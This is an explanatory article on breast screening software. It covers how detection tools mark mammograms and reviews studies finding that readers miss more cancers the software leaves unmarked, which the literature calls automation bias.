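# Cancers Missed When Detection Software Leaves Them Unmarked in Breast Screening

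## How screening mammograms are read and what detection software adds

Breast screening is the regular X-raying of women who have no symptoms, to find breast cancer early. The people who interpret the X-ray images, called mammograms, are known as readers. Most are radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images), but in some countries trained radiographers and breast clinicians also do this work. Since the late 1990s manufacturers have sold software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a reader to look at. None of this software marks every cancer, and for more than twenty years researchers have asked whether readers who use it miss the unmarked cancers more often than they would have on their own.

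### From the images to the decision

A screening examination normally produces four images, two views of each breast. A reader examines all four and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. These involve more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

Cancer is rare among screened women. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, a 1999 trade article by Hardin, quotes the chairman of the software company R2 Technology, who said that screening finds three to six cancers per 1,000 women and that a reader normally reads 30 to 50 cases in a sitting. At that rate, twenty sittings of 50 cases would contain three to six cancers in total, and many sittings would contain none. Rates vary with the women's ages and the gap between screens, but readers everywhere spend nearly all of their day on normal breasts.

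In the United States, one radiologist usually interprets each mammogram alone. Many European programmes, including the British one, use double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram, so one may catch a cancer that the other overlooks. If they disagree, another reader or a panel decides in a step called arbitration.

A woman who is not recalled is invited to her next screening one to three years later, depending on the country. A breast cancer diagnosed before then is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers grew after the screening, some do not show on the earlier images even when a radiologist knows where to look, and others were visible. To tell them apart, radiologists review the earlier mammogram and judge whether it should have led to recall.

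A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer the reader does not recall. For software, sensitivity is the share of cancers it marks in the right place, and specificity is the share of normal examinations it leaves unmarked. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that for every 80 cancers American screening detected, another 20 went undetected until later. About half of those 20 had features that the radiologist overlooked, and the other half had features that looked benign. The overlooked cancers are the natural target for software that marks locations on a mammogram.

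### How the software arrives at a mark

The older products, called computer-aided detection (CAD), were first used with film. In R2's ImageChecker M1000, as Hardin described it, a technician fed each film into a laser scanner that turned it into a digital image. The program then searched for calcifications, tiny bright specks that can accompany early cancer, and used a triangle to mark three or more within a patch about 2.5 mm wide. It also searched for masses, which are larger bright patches, and for the fine spokes that radiate from some malignant ones. It used an asterisk to mark a mass or group of spokes that met its criteria. The program weighted each candidate area by its shape and grouping, and displayed a mark only where the weight exceeded a set threshold. Processing four images took about four minutes. The marks appeared on monitors above the light table or, in some British experiments,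 on paper printouts.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an average of 2.06 software marks per case and a sensitivity of around 90%. At that rate, 1,000 women's mammograms would carry about 2,000 marks, though only a handful of the women would have cancer. In the test sets of the British trial that these researchers followed up, the software left only 23% to 41% of the normal cases unmarked. Because unmarked examinations were the exception, a reader might come to find one reassuring.

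AI aids, the deep-learning products that have followed CAD, show more than a symbol. A deep-learning program learns which image patterns go with cancer from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. One such product, MammoScreen, marks findings and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 to each finding, each breast and the whole examination, according to the device summary published by Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces FDA filings. iCAD's *ProFound AI DBT 3.1. Software Labeling and User Manual* (2024) describes a product that similarly gives a certainty score to each finding and a score to the case. It works on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices.

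When CAD missed a cancer, it only left the cancer unmarked. An AI aid can also give the woman's whole examination a low score, which is much closer than a missing mark to a statement that she is well.

Both generations of software depend on a threshold that someone has to choose. In an invented example, the program gives a real cancer a score of 40 and a harmless overlap of tissue a score of 60. With the threshold at 30, it marks both areas, including the cancer. At 50, it marks only the harmless overlap, and at 70 it marks nothing. In this case, a threshold high enough to remove the false mark also removes the mark on the cancer.

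Hospitals have sometimes made this choice themselves. Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual*, which covers a later version of the same product, warns that sensitivity depends on the operating point each site selects. A better program can ease the trade-off. In January 1999 the FDA approved new ImageChecker software that, according to beudamed's device-database entry *P970058 S002*, significantly cut extraneous marks and modestly raised sensitivity for masses. Within any one version of the program, though, settings that produce fewer false marks also leave more cancers unmarked.

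### Two kinds of software miss, two kinds of reader error

The invented case included both ways that software can miss a cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, call a cancer "unmarked" if the program put no mark anywhere on the mammogram, and "incorrectly marked" (from here on, "wrongly marked") if it put marks only in the wrong places. A cancer that the software marks counts as correctly marked, however many false marks there are around it.

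When the software marks a cancer wrongly, the reader still goes back to the images and may notice the tumour while checking a harmless shadow. The reader may also recall the woman because of the shadow, and later tests can then find the cancer by luck. The reader gets neither chance when the cancer is unmarked. A higher threshold leaves more cancers unmarked because some correctly marked cancers lose their only mark and some wrongly marked ones lose the false marks that would have prompted a second look.

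The terms for readers' errors with detection software come from aviation. Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in 1998 while studying pilots in a simulated flight, according to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. Automation bias covers errors that people make with an automated aid and would not have made without it. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not signal it, as when a reader does not recall a woman with cancer because the software did not mark it. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong, for instance by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark.

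A missed unmarked cancer is not necessarily an omission error in this sense, because cancers that software fails to mark tend to be hard for people to detect too, and the reader might well have missed the same one unaided. Only a comparison with unaided reading can separate the two explanations. Several experiments have made that comparison and found that readers may miss more unmarked cancers when they can see the software's output.

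### Where the software enters the reading

How much room there is for such errors depends on when the reader sees the output, if at all.

ImageChecker's makers designed it to show its marks after a first read. The reader interprets the mammogram alone, switches on the marks, checks the original images for anything he or she passed over, and then decides whether to recall the woman. If the reader follows this routine exactly, the software can add recalls but never remove them, and a cancer it leaves unmarked is as likely to be found as it would be without the software. This is true only if the reader searches as hard the first time as if no marks were coming, and does not dismiss a suspicious area because it is unmarked.

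Most AI aids instead display marks during reading, which manufacturers call concurrent use. The labels of ProFound AI and MammoScreen specify this, as does iCAD's *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software Labeling and User Manual* for an earlier product. Concurrent use saves a step, but the reader never forms an unaided opinion, so the marks and scores can influence the search from the start.

An independent AI reader takes one of the two places in double reading and gives its own recall decision. The human reader does not see this decision until after making their own, so it cannot influence their first judgement. If the software misses a cancer that the human reader would recall, the case goes to arbitration, where someone has to choose between the human's recall decision and the software's low-risk score.

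Programmes can also use AI to sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them, so that two readers see those with high scores and one reader, or none, sees those with low scores. A cancer in a low-scoring examination then gets less human attention even if no reader is biased.

American rules separate software that helps detect abnormalities from software that triages cases or recommends a diagnosis. The FDA moved detection aids into a less strict device class in 2020. The current rule, as reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, covers software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image. It does not cover using software to triage cases, recommend a diagnosis or replace a qualified radiologist's review. The agency had dealt with triage and diagnosis software separately, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

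The term "second reader" can mean three things in breast screening. In ordinary double reading, it means a second person, with or without software. A trade report, Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*, used it for ImageChecker, which showed marks to a radiologist who had already read the films. In recent European work, it often means an independent AI reader that replaces a person. A finding about "AI as second reader" may therefore concern a person who looks at marks or a program whose output nobody sees until the readings are complete, and the risk from an unmarked cancer is quite different in the two arrangements.

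### The 1998 approval

R2 Technology applied to the FDA for approval of ImageChecker in December 1997. The agency approved it on 26 June 1998, after an advisory panel of radiology experts had backed it unanimously. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports that William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, said at the panel's meeting that the device could pick out 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were then identifying. The FDA told the public that the device had raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It said it had based its decision on the panel's advice and on the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

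The central evidence comes from *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne and colleagues, 2000). The study began with 1,083 biopsy-proven cancers found by screening at 13 facilities. For 427 of these, the researchers also had the woman's previous screening mammogram, which had not led to a diagnosis. With hindsight, 286 of the 427 cancers (67%) were visible on the earlier images. Because cancers are easier to see when their location is known, panels of radiologists also reviewed those images blind and judged that 115 (27%) warranted recall. Treating the 115 as missed and the 427 as found gives the original radiologists a sensitivity of 427 out of 542, or 79%. When run on the 115 missed cancers, the software correctly marked 89 (77%) and missed the other 26.

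The researchers concluded that the software could potentially have cut the radiologists' misses by 77%, but that figure measures the software's performance, not the performance of anyone using it. According to Alberdi and colleagues (2005), a figure of this kind becomes a real gain only if two assumptions hold. Readers must recognise and recall every cancer that the software marks correctly, and they must still recall every cancer they would have caught unaided, including those the software gets wrong. The second assumption means that a missing mark does no harm, which is the point in dispute.

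One part of the study observed radiologists at work. Fourteen of them recalled 8.3% of women before the system was introduced and 7.6% afterwards, so the feared increase in recalls did not occur. But the overall rate does not show whether the software changed which women were recalled, because a few more recalls for marked areas and a few fewer for unmarked ones would have left it much the same. Later evaluations in everyday American practice were far less favourable to CAD than the approval studies had been.

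The possibility of harm was known in 1998. The approval order in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record specifies that the radiologist sees the marks only after completing the initial reading. The manufacturer warned users on the device's label not to let a missing mark discourage them from investigating something they had found. Hologic, which later took over the product, kept that warning in its manual and added that the program does not mark all suspicious areas, detects calcifications better than masses, is less sensitive in dense breasts and to masses over 2.5 cm, and cannot detect changes since an earlier mammogram. Hologic also advised each radiologist to monitor how the device affected his or her own results.

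This warning is a weak safeguard. Alberdi and colleagues object in their handbook chapter that such a warning helps only readers who are aware that they treat a missing mark as evidence. It also addresses a reader who has already found something, so it does not protect a woman whose cancer the reader never noticed because the search was slightly less thorough than usual.

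## An experiment built around cancers the software had missed

Researchers need many unmarked cancers to find out whether a missing mark leads readers to miss cancers, and ordinary test sets contain very few. Alberdi and colleagues, specialists in software reliability and psychology, ran into this problem while analysing an earlier British trial of ImageChecker. Reliability engineers often need to know how likely one part of a system is to fail when another has already failed, and the team wanted this figure for the reader and the software. The trial had 60 cancers, but the software had missed only about 16 of them, and on most of those it had marked the wrong places. Each of the trial's three sets of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers with no mark at all. The team therefore built a new test set and published the results in 2004.

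### Sixty cases, thirty cancers

R2 Technology supplied the mammograms from the collection it used to train its software. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening had settled the diagnosis in every case. R2 had newer versions of the program by then, but the team used the output of the version in the trial so that the marks would look familiar to readers who had taken part in that trial.

The researchers wanted to include as many software misses as they could without the readers noticing, because readers who noticed might change how they used the marks. They kept the set at 60 cases and included 30 cancers, slightly more than the 15 to 25 in each earlier set. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, close to the 11 to 13 in the earlier sets. It had marked 11 wrongly and left 9 unmarked. Nobody told the readers that this lowered the software's sensitivity to 33%, from about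 70% in the trial.

The set matched the earlier ones less closely in the number of cases the software left unmarked. The paper's text gives the software's specificity on the 30 normal cases as 27%, which is within the trial's range, but its table of cases lists 18 of the 30 as unmarked, or 60%. According to the table, 27 of the 60 cases had no mark, including 9 cancers, compared with at most 13 unmarked cases in any earlier set.

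In Study 1, twenty readers from three British screening centres, all of whom had taken part in the trial, read the cases with the software. They examined the films on a viewer, with the software's marks on a paper printout beside it, and had instructions to look at the films in the normal way first. For each case they chose "recall", "no recall" or one of two intermediate answers that called for discussion.

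The team had planned no comparison group, because it wanted only to measure how often readers failed when the software failed. But the study's readers recalled 52% of the cancers, while readers using the software in the trial had recalled 76%. Either the missing and misplaced marks had misled the study's readers, or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the team ran Study 2, where 19 other readers interpreted the same 60 cases without the software.

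### What the two groups decided

The table gives the share of decisions that were correct, meaning recall for a cancer and no recall for a normal case.

| Type of case | Cases | With software (Study 1) | Without software (Study 2) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Wrongly marked cancers | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
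| Unmarked normal cases | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 |
| Normal cases with false marks | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 |

Readers without the software recalled 68% of the cancers on average, 16 points more than readers with it. The difference was statistically significant for unmarked cancers and for wrongly marked ones, but not for correctly marked ones. Seven of the nine unmarked cancers were each recalled by no more than two of the 20 readers with the software. Two of those seven were recalled by none of the 20, although six readers without the software recalled one and four recalled the other.

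Even unaided readers recalled fewer than half of the unmarked cancers, so these were hard for anyone to detect. To check whether some were impossible to see, the team asked six of the most senior readers from Study 2 to look at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers then classed six cancers, four unmarked and two wrongly marked, as probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers recalled 54%. For wrongly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. These differences remained statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers were left, and another five might have given a rather different result.

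Among the discarded cases, unaided readers recalled the four invisible unmarked cancers in about 35% of their decisions, and readers with the software did so in about 6% (calculated from the published percentages). If the senior readers were right that nobody could have seen these tumours, the unaided readers must have recalled the women for some other reason. They may have noticed a harmless shadow, or distrusted the films, since the senior readers rated nearly all six cases as both dense and technically poor. At least some of the gap between the groups therefore came from how ready they were to recall a woman rather than how well they could see her cancer.

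### How much of the gap comes from the missing marks

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications. Both had seven radiographers, but Study 1 had twelve radiologists and one breast clinician, while Study 2 had six of each. The unaided readers also recorded their findings on a blank diagram of the breasts instead of a printed copy of the mammogram. All the Study 1 readers and eleven of the Study 2 readers had read cases unaided in the earlier trial, so the team could have compared the groups' unaided performance there, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

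The results for correctly marked cancers give some reason to doubt that the groups were equivalent. A correct mark should help a reader, yet the readers who had those marks did 9 points worse than the readers who did not. If this reflects a general difference between the groups, it should also be subtracted from the other gaps, leaving 25 − 9 = 16 points for unmarked cancers and 4 points for wrongly marked ones. Without the six probably invisible cancers, these gaps are 12 and 3 points.

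A general difference of 9 points would not be enough to explain the result for unmarked cancers, but this subtraction does not show that missing marks caused the other 16 points. The 9-point figure is based on ten cancers, so it could be due to chance. The software might also have made its users more reluctant to recall anyone, in which case the subtraction removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

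Comparing differences in percentage points can also mislead, because the same change in strictness can produce a larger gap on harder cases. Unaided readers recalled 90% of the correctly marked cancers, so another group's rate could be at most 10 points higher but much further below. Odds, the number of recalls for every decision not to recall, allow a fairer comparison. For correctly marked cancers, the odds were 9 to 1 without the software and about 4.3 to 1 with it, which is lower by a factor of 2.1. The odds were also lower with the software by a factor of 2.4 for visible unmarked cancers, 2.1 for unmarked normal cases, and 1.7 for both cancers and normal cases with marks only in the wrong places. These odds and factors are calculated from the recall percentages.

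On this measure, readers with the software were roughly half as ready to recall a woman in every kind of case, and the visible unmarked cancers differed only slightly from the rest. Including the four invisible ones raises the factor for unmarked cancers to 3.2. The experiment cannot show whether the readers with the software were already stricter about recall or the software made them stricter in all cases, because either would produce this pattern.

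Readers with the software missed more cancers, but they also recalled fewer healthy women, and this higher specificity fits the same pattern. They recalled 6% of the women with unmarked normal mammograms, compared with 12% for unaided readers, which was the only statistically significant difference among the normal cases. With the software, the average reader recalled about 18 of the 60 women overall, compared with about 24 without it (arithmetic).

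The 25-point gap is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for these cases. In the earlier trial, the same readers read the same cancers with and without the software. Of the cancers the software had missed, they missed 59% with it and 57% without it (Alberdi et al., 2005). That comparison is a fairer test of the software, but most of those cancers had wrong marks, so the effect of having no mark remains uncertain.

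### From the test room to the clinic

Half of the women in this enriched test set had cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in real screening. Both groups read the same set, so the proportion of cancers cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have affected the size of that difference. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the software to miss. In a clinic, where nearly every unmarked mammogram is normal, a missing mark could reassure readers more than it did here. But clinic readers have earlier mammograms and colleagues to consult, which could make them depend less on the software's marks.

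A stronger objection is that the researchers concealed a fall in the software's sensitivity. Readers had learned in the trial that the software found most cancers, and the researchers then gave them a set in which it missed two-thirds. If readers missed cancers because they trusted the software, that tells us little about whether it was wise to trust it.

The objection is fair about the total number of missed cancers, because no clinic would see so many software failures in one sitting. It is weaker when applied to the chance of missing any one unmarked cancer. Readers in a clinic, like those in the experiment, expect the software to be reliable and have no warning when it fails, so that chance could be much the same.

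Ten of the twenty Study 1 readers returned a questionnaire comparing the new set with the trial. Eight thought the new set contained no more cancers than the earlier sets, and eight found the cases no harder to read. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought the marks were more useful this time because there were fewer distracting ones. The sample is small, but some experienced users evidently did not notice that the software was missing twice as large a share of the cancers, and some thought it had improved. Readers are annoyed by false marks every few minutes but don't notice when they overlook an unmarked cancer.

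### Three explanations for a missed unmarked cancer

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways the software could have caused some of the extra misses, if it caused any.

One possible explanation is that readers search less. The reader sees a printout with no marks, stops looking a little sooner than usual, and never notices the tumour. Psychologists have often called this complacency, a word the researchers dislike because it blames the person. They point out that readers can also search less without trusting the software, because examining and dismissing false marks takes time and concentration. An unmarked mammogram has no false marks to dismiss, but those in the preceding cases may already have tired the reader.

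Another is false reassurance, in which the reader notices the lesion, cannot decide whether it is dangerous, and takes the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. This reader is using a detection aid for diagnosis. The researchers call it "explicit diagnostic misuse" when a reader decides to recall a woman, then decides against it after looking at the marks.

A stricter standard for recall is harder to detect. A cautious reader working without software might recall a woman because of a faintly suspicious area. When the same reader knows that the software's marks will follow, they provisionally decide against recall and wait to see whether the area is marked. If it isn't, the decision stands. The reader has followed the prescribed order and reversed no decision, yet the woman would have been recalled without the software. If marks prompt extra recalls and the clinic can handle only a limited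 number, readers also have to become stricter about everything else.

The evidence for reassurance is the most direct. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that ethnographers who watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud saw some of them use a missing mark as evidence against recall. In the same paper, they called reduced search plausible but said they had found no evidence of it in the trial or the two follow-up studies. The invisible cancers also suggest that reduced search is not the whole explanation, since no amount of searching would have revealed those tumours. But readers with the software could still have searched less and so overlooked the harmless features that led others to recall the women.

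Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined more detailed data from the earlier trial, taken from the paper forms on which readers had marked every area they thought worth noting and graded how suspicious it looked. Where the software had not correctly marked a cancerous area, readers using it noted that area 4.7 percentage points less often than they did unaided, and graded it as suspicious 3.7 points less often. If readers had noticed these areas just as often with the software and only judged them more leniently, one would expect them to have noted as many but graded fewer as suspicious. The fall in both suggests that they overlooked some areas. But someone who sees an area and dismisses it may not note it down, so the forms cannot establish whether readers overlooked an area or saw and dismissed it. Eye-tracking, which researchers have since used with modern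 AI, can at least show whether a reader looked at the right place.

The explanations call for different remedies. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks makes it harder for them to withdraw a recall just because the software left no mark. It does little to prevent a stricter standard, because readers still know that the marks are coming. It could even make readers search less if the extra step adds time pressure, as Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009.

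### How far a missing mark should lower suspicion

A missing mark does carry information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much:

odds of cancer after seeing no mark = odds before × (share of cancers left unmarked ÷ share of healthy women left unmarked)

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 women who attend screening, 600 have cancer. The software leaves the cancer unmarked in 30 of them (5%) and marks nothing on the mammograms of 29,820 healthy women (30%). The ratio in the formula is 5 ÷ 30, or one-sixth. Before seeing the software's output, a reader should put the chance that any one woman has cancer at 0.6%. If there is no mark, the chance falls to 30 in 29,850, or about 0.1%. A reader with limited time has good reason to spend more of it on the marked mammograms.

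Suppose 1,000 of these women have mammograms with an area the reader is unsure about, and 120 of them have cancer, so the chance for each is 12%. The reader recalls anyone whose chance of cancer is above 5%, so working alone they would recall all 1,000. With the software, the reader divides the odds of cancer by six when there is no mark. This lowers the chance to 2.2%, so the reader does not recall the unmarked women.

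If the software performs as well on these doubtful cases as it does on average, it leaves 6 of the 120 cancers and 264 of the 880 healthy women unmarked. By relying on the missing mark, the reader spares those 264 women a recall but misses 6 cancers that he or she would have recalled without the software. This is the right policy by the reader's own 5% standard.

But software is unlikely to perform equally well on easy and doubtful cancers. Alberdi and colleagues found that unaided readers in the earlier trial also tended to miss the cancers that the software missed. Suppose that 24 of the software's 30 unmarked cancers are among the 120 doubtful ones. The software still leaves 5% of all cancers unmarked, but 20% of the doubtful ones. For the doubtful cases, the ratio in the formula becomes 20 ÷ 30, or two-thirds, and a missing mark lowers the chance of cancer only from 12% to 8.3%. This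 is still above the 5% threshold, so the reader should recall the woman. A reader who keeps using the average ratio misses 24 cancers to spare the same 264 healthy women from recall.

So a missing mark deserves the least weight on doubtful lesions, where a reader most wants help. The reader also has no practical way to find the right ratio for the lesion on the screen, because manufacturers report how the software performs on cancers in general.

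Whether it is rational to rely on a missing mark depends partly on the alternative. In the 2005 conference abstract *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues call the practice arguably "a rational strategy" for normal cases, since nearly all unmarked cases are normal. In a journal article the same year, Alberdi and colleagues go further and argue that telling readers to ignore missing marks altogether may be "normatively incorrect", because it asks them to throw away useful evidence. Ignoring the missing marks may also be psychologically impossible. They suggest teaching readers a rule of thumb that gives a missing mark roughly the weight it deserves. In 2009, Alberdi and colleagues described a reader who becomes stricter about unmarked areas. The correct marks help this reader miss fewer cancers overall, but the reader also misses some that he or she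 would have caught alone, so the software moves the risk from some women to others.

A reader adds most to the software by catching the cancers it misses, but one who relies on it to the point of treating unmarked areas as free of cancer will tend to miss the same ones. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues more generally that a person using a fallible program can do worse than they would without it, even when the program alone would do better than the person.

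In philosophy, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways people can be at fault for following a machine. It associates negligence with following a system's output, or its lack of an alert, without checking evidence within easy reach, and excessive deference with following it despite knowing of evidence against it. Reduced search resembles negligence, and false reassurance resembles excessive deference. But one of the paper's examples is a pilot who could check the autopilot against an altimeter, and a reader has no such instrument. The reader's evidence that the software missed something is a faint shadow that might be nothing, so giving the software some weight need not be a failure of duty. A stricter standard fits neither description well, because the reader may have looked carefully and may not realise that the standard has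 changed.

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that experience alone will teach readers how much weight to give the software. Readers learn through practice that the software can fail, but also that it is usually right when it places no mark. They mostly notice its failures on cancers they can find without help. When a reader misses an unmarked cancer, the error may come to light only months or years later, if the woman develops symptoms or the next screening finds the tumour.

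## A British trial whose average result hid opposite effects

The 2004 experiment compared two groups of readers who may have differed from the start. The trial it grew out of does not have this weakness, because all 50 of its readers read every case both with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data several times over the following years and concluded that this average hid how the software helped readers on some cancers and hindered them on others.

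### Fifty readers and 180 cases

The British health service funded the trial to find out whether ImageChecker was worth using in its screening programme. Taylor, Champness and colleagues ran it at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002, and reported it in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005). Thirty radiologists, fifteen radiographers and five breast clinicians took part, all of whom normally read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

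The test set had 120 normal cases and 60 cancers. Screening had found 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that the original readers had missed and that an expert panel, reviewing the same films, thought they should have caught. The software correctly marked 36 of the 40 cancers found at screening but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers.

Each reader went through the cases twice, in an order drawn at random for that reader. Both times the reader had the films on a viewer and a printed copy beside them. In one reading, the printed copy also showed the software's marks. The organisers trained the readers to use the software and asked them to decide as if nobody else would read the case.

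Readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions (24.7%) without the software and 724 (24.2%) with it. They wrongly recalled about 18% of the normal cases either way. Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that the software affected more and less able readers differently.

In a follow-up, 35 readers interpreted another 120 cases, chosen to favour the software. Each of the 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the organisers preferred cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, an increase just short of statistical significance. Taylor and colleagues concluded that they had not made the case for the software in British screening, where it would have added to costs. They suggested that it produced too many false marks and did poorly on subtle cancers, and that a mark could not help a reader judge whether an area was malignant.

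Another possibility is that readers simply ignored the marks. If so, a missing mark could hardly have done any harm.

### How decisions changed between the two readings

To test this, Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's two decisions about the same case. The last two columns of the table count only the decisions that changed.

| Type of case | Wrong without software | Wrong with software | Right only with software | Right only without software |
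|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 14.0% | 12.4% | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers the software missed | 57.1% | 59.4% | 73 | 89 |
| Normal cases with no mark | 15.5% | 9.7% | 103 | 42 |
| Normal cases with false marks | 18.9% | 20.0% | 443 | 495 |

Readers changed their minds about a cancer in 422 of 2,988 pairs of readings, or 14%. These changes alone don't show that the software had an effect, because people sometimes judge the same films differently on a second reading. But more decisions changed for the better than for the worse when the software had marked the cancer correctly, and more changed for the worse when it had missed the cancer.

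Fisher's exact test, a standard test for tables of counts, gives a probability of 0.027 that chance alone would produce so large a contrast between the two groups of cancers. The test treats the 422 changes as independent, but they come from only 60 cancers, of which the software missed about 15, so a few unusual cases could account for many of the changes. The researchers also ran a test that counts each cancer once, which gives a probability of 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

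This is good evidence that readers did not ignore the software, but much weaker evidence that they missed cancers because of it. For the cancers the software missed, the split was 89 to 73, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

The normal cases are the clearest sign that a missing mark influences readers. When a normal mammogram had no marks, the recall rate fell significantly, from 15.5% without the software to 9.7% with it. In the 2004 experiment, readers using the software were less likely to recall women in every kind of case, which made it hard to separate the effect of missing marks from a generally stricter standard. A stricter standard for everyone cannot explain the British result, because the same readers became less likely to recall healthy women with no marks but, if anything, slightly more likely to recall those with false marks.

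This reassurance benefits a healthy woman by sparing her further tests, but it becomes dangerous if readers are equally reassured when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. The trial had too few unmarked cancers to measure that danger directly.

Readers missed cancers 741 times when they worked without the software, which had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those cases. Alberdi and colleagues calculated that if readers had acted on all those marks and made no new mistakes, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. It actually fell by about half a percentage point.

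Harm from the software's errors explains only a small part of that shortfall. Readers missed the cancers that the software left unmarked 18 more times when they used it than when they did not. Without that increase, their overall miss rate with the software would have been 23.6% instead of 24.2%. The much larger problem was that readers still missed cancers the software had marked correctly, 279 times in all. Observers saw readers dismiss many marks as false, and the trial data show that some dismissed marks were on cancers. The opposite effects were both small, and the software would have helped only a little even if they had not cancelled out.

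The net effect depends on the share of cancers that the software marks correctly. Readers' miss rate fell by about 1.6 points on correctly marked cancers and rose by about 2.3 points on the rest. At those rates, software reduces misses overall if it correctly marks more than about 60% of cancers, and increases them if it marks fewer. ImageChecker marked 75% in the trial but only 33% in the 2004 experiment, where the miss rate would have risen by about one point at the same rates. The measured gap was 12 points, even after the researchers had set aside the six cancers that were probably invisible. Most of that gap must therefore have come from something else, such as differences between the two groups of readers or the larger number of cancers with no mark at all.

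### The best readers and the hardest cancers

Averages over all 50 readers could also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such differences in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* by giving every cancer and every reader a score.

A cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it without the software. All 50 readers recalled 18 of the 60 cancers, so these have a difficulty of 0. The average was 0.24. A reader's discriminating ability is:

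discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of the women with cancer and correctly does not recall 75% of the healthy women has an ability of 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55. This equals the share of women with cancer recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. Recalling women at random would score about 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. Without the software, the trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

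The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. They fitted one model to the decisions made without the software and another to those made with it. Each model estimates the probability that a reader of a given ability will recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The fitting procedure started from a constant and could add ability, difficulty, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. It kept a term only if the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for added complexity. The software's estimated effect for any pairing of reader and cancer is the second model's estimate minus the first's.

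For a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers had missed, the estimated chance of recall rose from 0.66 without the software to 0.75 with it. For a reader at the top of the ability range and a cancer that half the readers had missed, the estimated chance fell from 0.74 to 0.51.

When the researchers plotted these estimates, an ability of about 0.65 seemed to separate the readers the software helped from those it hindered. Six readers were above that line and 44 below it. The researchers also divided the cancers into 45 easier ones, which fewer than half the readers had missed, and 15 harder ones, then checked the pattern against the readers' actual decisions. With the software, sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 0.016 among the 44 readers below the line (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028), while the six best readers' sensitivity on the harder cancers fell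 by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

The fall is nine times the size of the rise but applies to far fewer decisions. Multiplying each change by the number of decisions it applies to gives about 32 more recalls among the 44 readers and about 13 fewer among the six. The difference, about 19, is close to the trial's net gain of 17 recalls.

Povyakalo and colleagues contrast their results with the claim in ImageChecker's FDA labelling that using the device as directed does not increase the potential for missed lesions. They conclude that the software can systematically make some readers worse at detecting some cancers, and that the original trial found no overall effect because gains and losses cancelled out.

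### How far thirteen decisions can be trusted

The researchers call their analysis exploratory. The main reason for caution is that they chose the dividing line, 0.65, after seeing where the software appeared to help and where it appeared to hinder. Choosing it this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the two sides, because the choice partly reflects chance variation in the data. The confidence intervals do not account for this. A new trial with the same line fixed in advance would be a much better test.

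The result also comes from only six readers. Without the software, they recalled the harder cancers in 36 of 89 decisions, and the reported fall implies that they did so in about 23 with it. Two or three readers who were tired or unusually cautious during one session could have produced much of that difference.

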